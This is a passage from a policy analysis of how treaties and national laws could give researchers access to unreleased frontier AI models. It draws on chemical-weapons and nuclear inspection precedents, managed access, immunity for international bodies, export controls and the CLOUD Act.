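Before any training run that needs approval, the treaty's technical body would get supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the US and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site, and couldn't remove any data or storage devices. The technical body could also demand the finished model and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

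The draft would give deep access only to officials. The technical body's own staff would test the models, and other governments would need the owner's agreement to use a model they hadn't trained. The body's head could publish detailed information if that might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The draft also allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, which could perhaps cover a research programme, but either the US or China could veto an exception.

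The two countries could also block inspections of suspected cheating. A member could ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, but the executive council would have to approve it unanimously. If the US suspected a secret Chinese project, China could veto the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under that convention.

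Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest a way around this reluctance to accuse. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to request one. Their proposed organisation would mostly monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with visits as a backup. They based the design on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties' own inspectors did the work 95 percent of the time, while treaties with many members used an international body's inspectors 47 percent of the time.

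Both treaties are still proposals. When Scher and colleagues (2026) published theirs in conference proceedings in July, they acknowledged that the political will for it didn't yet exist. Andersson Sundén and colleagues set aside the question of whether the US and China would ever agree.

### Why a treaty seldom binds a company

A treaty is a promise between states. If a company in one member state refuses to cooperate, the other members can complain to that state's government, but they usually can't take the company to court.

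A treaty can bind companies directly. The Montreal Convention of 1999 makes airlines liable for injuries to passengers on international flights, and American courts apply it without any further statute. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty becomes enforceable domestic law only if Congress passes a statute or the treaty shows that it should apply directly. In Britain, a treaty normally can't change people's duties until Parliament legislates. A duty to open a model would also need penalties, an agency and a budget, which only national legislatures can supply.

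### From a treaty to a private chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and now has 193 parties. Each party must forbid people and companies on its territory to make or use chemical weapons, and must pass criminal laws to enforce the ban. It must also declare certain civilian plants and let international inspectors visit them.

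Suppose an American company makes 20 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, which is used in ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US must declare any plant that makes more than one tonne of this chemical a year, and inspectors may visit any that makes more than ten. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998 to meet these duties. The Commerce Department then wrote regulations that require the company to report its production, which the US declares to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

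If the OPCW chooses the plant for a routine inspection, it gives the US government at least 48 hours' notice. American officials ask the owner for consent and accompany the inspectors. If the owner refuses consent, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty, which the 1998 act set at up to $25,000 a day.

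The inspectors have up to 96 hours to check that the plant matches its declaration and isn't diverting chemicals to weapons. They can examine records and equipment and take samples. But Congress limited the treaty in the same act that carries it out. The act forbids sending the samples to a laboratory abroad and lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in the US as a precedent for controlling private AI companies. A research broker could work the same way. A treaty would require each government to provide access, a national law would require developers to grant it, and a national agency would arrange it for researchers. This can be slow. The US ratified the convention in April 1997, but inspections of its private chemical plants didn't begin until May 2000.

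### Managed access and the confidentiality annex

The convention protects a company's secrets during a challenge inspection through "managed access". The host government may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

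A broker could use most of this. During a study of whether a model deceives its testers, the developer could lock unrelated files and hide its customers' names. If the developer had 500 checkpoints, the researchers could choose 20 at random, making it hard to show them only the harmless ones. Covering equipment wouldn't work as well, because researchers often can't tell in advance which parts of a model they need to see. The duty to offer an alternative is probably the most useful part, because the developer couldn't end the discussion by claiming secrecy.

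Under the convention's confidentiality annex, OPCW staff see only the information they need for their work, and sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The organisation's head can waive their immunity for a serious breach. A special commission handles disputes between a state and the OPCW over leaks.

But under the annex, the OPCW isn't liable for leaks by its staff, and a company can't itself bring a case before the commission. The American statute partly fills this gap by letting a company sue the US government if an OPCW inspector's actions take its property. A research treaty should require every member to offer a similar remedy, because a developer that knows whom to sue after a leak has one less reason to resist.

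### What nuclear safeguards add

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works on a much larger scale than the OPCW, which has only about 100 inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. Traditional nuclear safeguards focus on material that states have declared. After inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997 to help it find undeclared nuclear work.

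A state that accepts the protocol must describe its nuclear fuel research even when no nuclear material is involved. The IAEA may visit additional places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site it is already inspecting. The host can use managed access to protect commercial secrets, among other things.

This is closer to what a broker needs than a visit to a declared chemical plant, because the most important work at an AI developer may involve models it hasn't announced. A treaty could require governments to keep a confidential list of their developers' unreleased models, so the broker would at least know what to ask for.

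But states with nuclear weapons have kept large exceptions. The American version lets the US exclude activities and places of direct national security significance. The US signed the protocol in 1998 but did not pass the necessary statute until 2006 or bring the protocol into force until 2009.

### Where the comparison fails

By measuring a state's stock, nuclear inspectors can detect that eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, are missing. But copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a copy fits on one ordinary hard drive. Because an inventory won't reveal copying afterwards, a treaty on access has to prevent it.

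The staff would also be harder to keep, because the companies they inspect would want to hire them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. University researchers would ease the shortage, since many accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their own research questions, but they may also join a developer later.

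Inspection and research also have different aims.

| | Chemical or nuclear inspection | Research access |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The treaty | The researcher |
| What the visitors look for | Signs of a known violation | Behaviour that nobody may have described before |
| How long a visit lasts | Usually hours or days | Often weeks or months |
| Who learns the result | Mainly the organisation and governments | Anyone who reads the paper |

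A treaty that copied the inspection rules would therefore give academics the wrong kind of access, even if it let them in. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a better model for publication. Its 1953 founding treaty requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. But CERN's member states pay for its machines, so no company can object when a physicist uses them. A treaty on AI access would have to combine CERN's duty to publish with the OPCW's protections for private property.

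### Sharing models and secrets across borders

A national broker could work with foreign institutes before any treaty existed. The U.S. House bill H.R. 9363 would let CAISI's successor share information, collaborate and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that count as foreign adversaries. The bill takes its definition of foreign adversary from a defence law that names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

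Under this clause, a British tester could spend a year at the American center. The clause mentions only information, so it wouldn't clearly allow the center to let a foreign institute use a developer's model. A foreign university probably wouldn't count as an institute similar to the center, so academics would have to come through their government's institute.

The clause could also expose developers to foreign enforcement, because the bill's bar on regulatory use covers only American governments. If the center passed a developer's report to the EU's AI Office, the Office could use it to enforce the AI Act. The bill should require a foreign institute to accept the same limit before it receives a company's information, with an exception for serious, imminent danger.

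Export controls could stop the exchange. Reading weights probably counts as receiving technology, so a broker with researchers from 20 countries might need licences for many of them. Congress or the Commerce Department could exempt the broker from this requirement. The department could do so by adding an AI broker to the existing licence exception that covers the IAEA and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A sudden order like the one it sent to Anthropic in June might still override that exception, so a statutory exemption would be safer.

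### What immunity would an international broker need?

If several governments founded the broker as an international organisation, it would hold secrets from rival companies in different countries. A court or the police in the host country could demand them. The broker would therefore need inviolable archives, which no national authority may search or seize, and its staff would need immunity for their official work.

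In the US, a 1945 law lets the president grant such protections by executive order. It covers only organisations in which the US takes part under a treaty or an act of Congress, so a group of universities wouldn't qualify. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that these organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can generally sue over commercial activities in the US. A broker that charged developers or researchers fees might face such lawsuits unless its treaty gave it stronger protection.

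Too much immunity would make developers less willing to cooperate, because a company whose weights leaked would want to sue the broker and see the culprit prosecuted. The treaty should therefore protect the broker's files completely but give visiting researchers no immunity for leaks. For permanent staff, it could copy the OPCW's rule and let the broker's head waive immunity after a serious breach.

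### When one government gets a model and another doesn't

The Straits Times reported that the Trump administration was asking American developers to keep unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute. At the time, CAISI could still test those models under its own agreements. This difference in access shows why governments might want a treaty.

June's export controls also gave American testers a legal advantage, because British testers would have needed a licence to use Anthropic's two models. This probably made little practical difference while both models were switched off for everyone.

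The MOU between the two governments offered Britain no legal remedy in either case. A treaty could have required the US to give notice, explain its reasons and restore access once a specific danger had passed. It would probably still have contained a national security exception, as the chemical and nuclear agreements do, but the US would have had to invoke it openly.

### Should a broker begin with a treaty?

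A model released in one country can cause harm in every country, and a developer might move its work to wherever the rules are weakest. Many governments also lack the staff and computing power to test frontier models alone. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* assessed nine areas of AI policy by such factors and the need for compatible rules. It found strong benefits from handling model evaluations internationally, but lower or mixed benefits for reducing bias. An international broker might therefore concentrate on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and leave most studies of bias to national brokers.

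A treaty would also help researchers in countries without a frontier developer. A Kenyan law can't do much to help a Nairobi university study an American model unless the developer does business in Kenya and wants to keep doing so. A treaty could give that university the same right as Stanford to apply for access.

The main argument against starting with an international agreement is that it would take too long. Formal work on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980, 20 years before inspectors first visited a private American plant. In the US, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote. Even if the Senate agreed, Congress would often still have to pass an access statute, and passing that statute first could help researchers sooner.

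Treaty language is also hard to correct. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it didn't break the treaty. The two sides agreed on a better ban only in 1979. A treaty that defined frontier models by training computation could go out of date much faster, so its members would need a quick way to change the technical terms.

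Treaties are not permanent either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI. That treaty had detailed verification rules, but it ran for only 15 years, and either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. A two-year research project could outlast such a notice period, so an access treaty should let approved projects finish after a member leaves.

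A faster route would start with national laws and connect them. Congress took a similar approach in the 2018 CLOUD Act, which deals with electronic evidence in criminal cases. The act lets the government make agreements with countries that meet certain legal standards, and Congress can block each one. Under the agreement with Britain, in effect since 2022, British authorities can send orders for data directly to American companies. British law creates the duty to comply, and the agreement lifts the American legal restrictions that would otherwise prevent companies from doing so.

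An American access statute could likewise let the broker accept researchers vetted by a trusted foreign broker, provided the foreign broker's country gave American researchers access to its own developers' models. The US and a few allies could begin without waiting for China or the UN. Even a small group would cover much of what researchers want to study, because the US has most of the leading developers. It wouldn't cover Chinese developers' closed models, which is the main reason to want a wider treaty later.

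### The university team's request

No current international agreement would give the university team access to the unreleased model's weights. The UK-US MOU and the network of institutes both depend on the developer's consent, and the UN panel can't request a model. The Council of Europe convention isn't in force and excludes most research on unreleased systems. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let officials examine models, but it wouldn't give the team a right to take part or publish.

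A new treaty could oblige governments to provide such access, but the broker would still need a national law to overcome the developer's refusal. The team could publish its findings if both the treaty and that law protected publication. Any foreign members would also need an exemption from export controls before they saw the weights.
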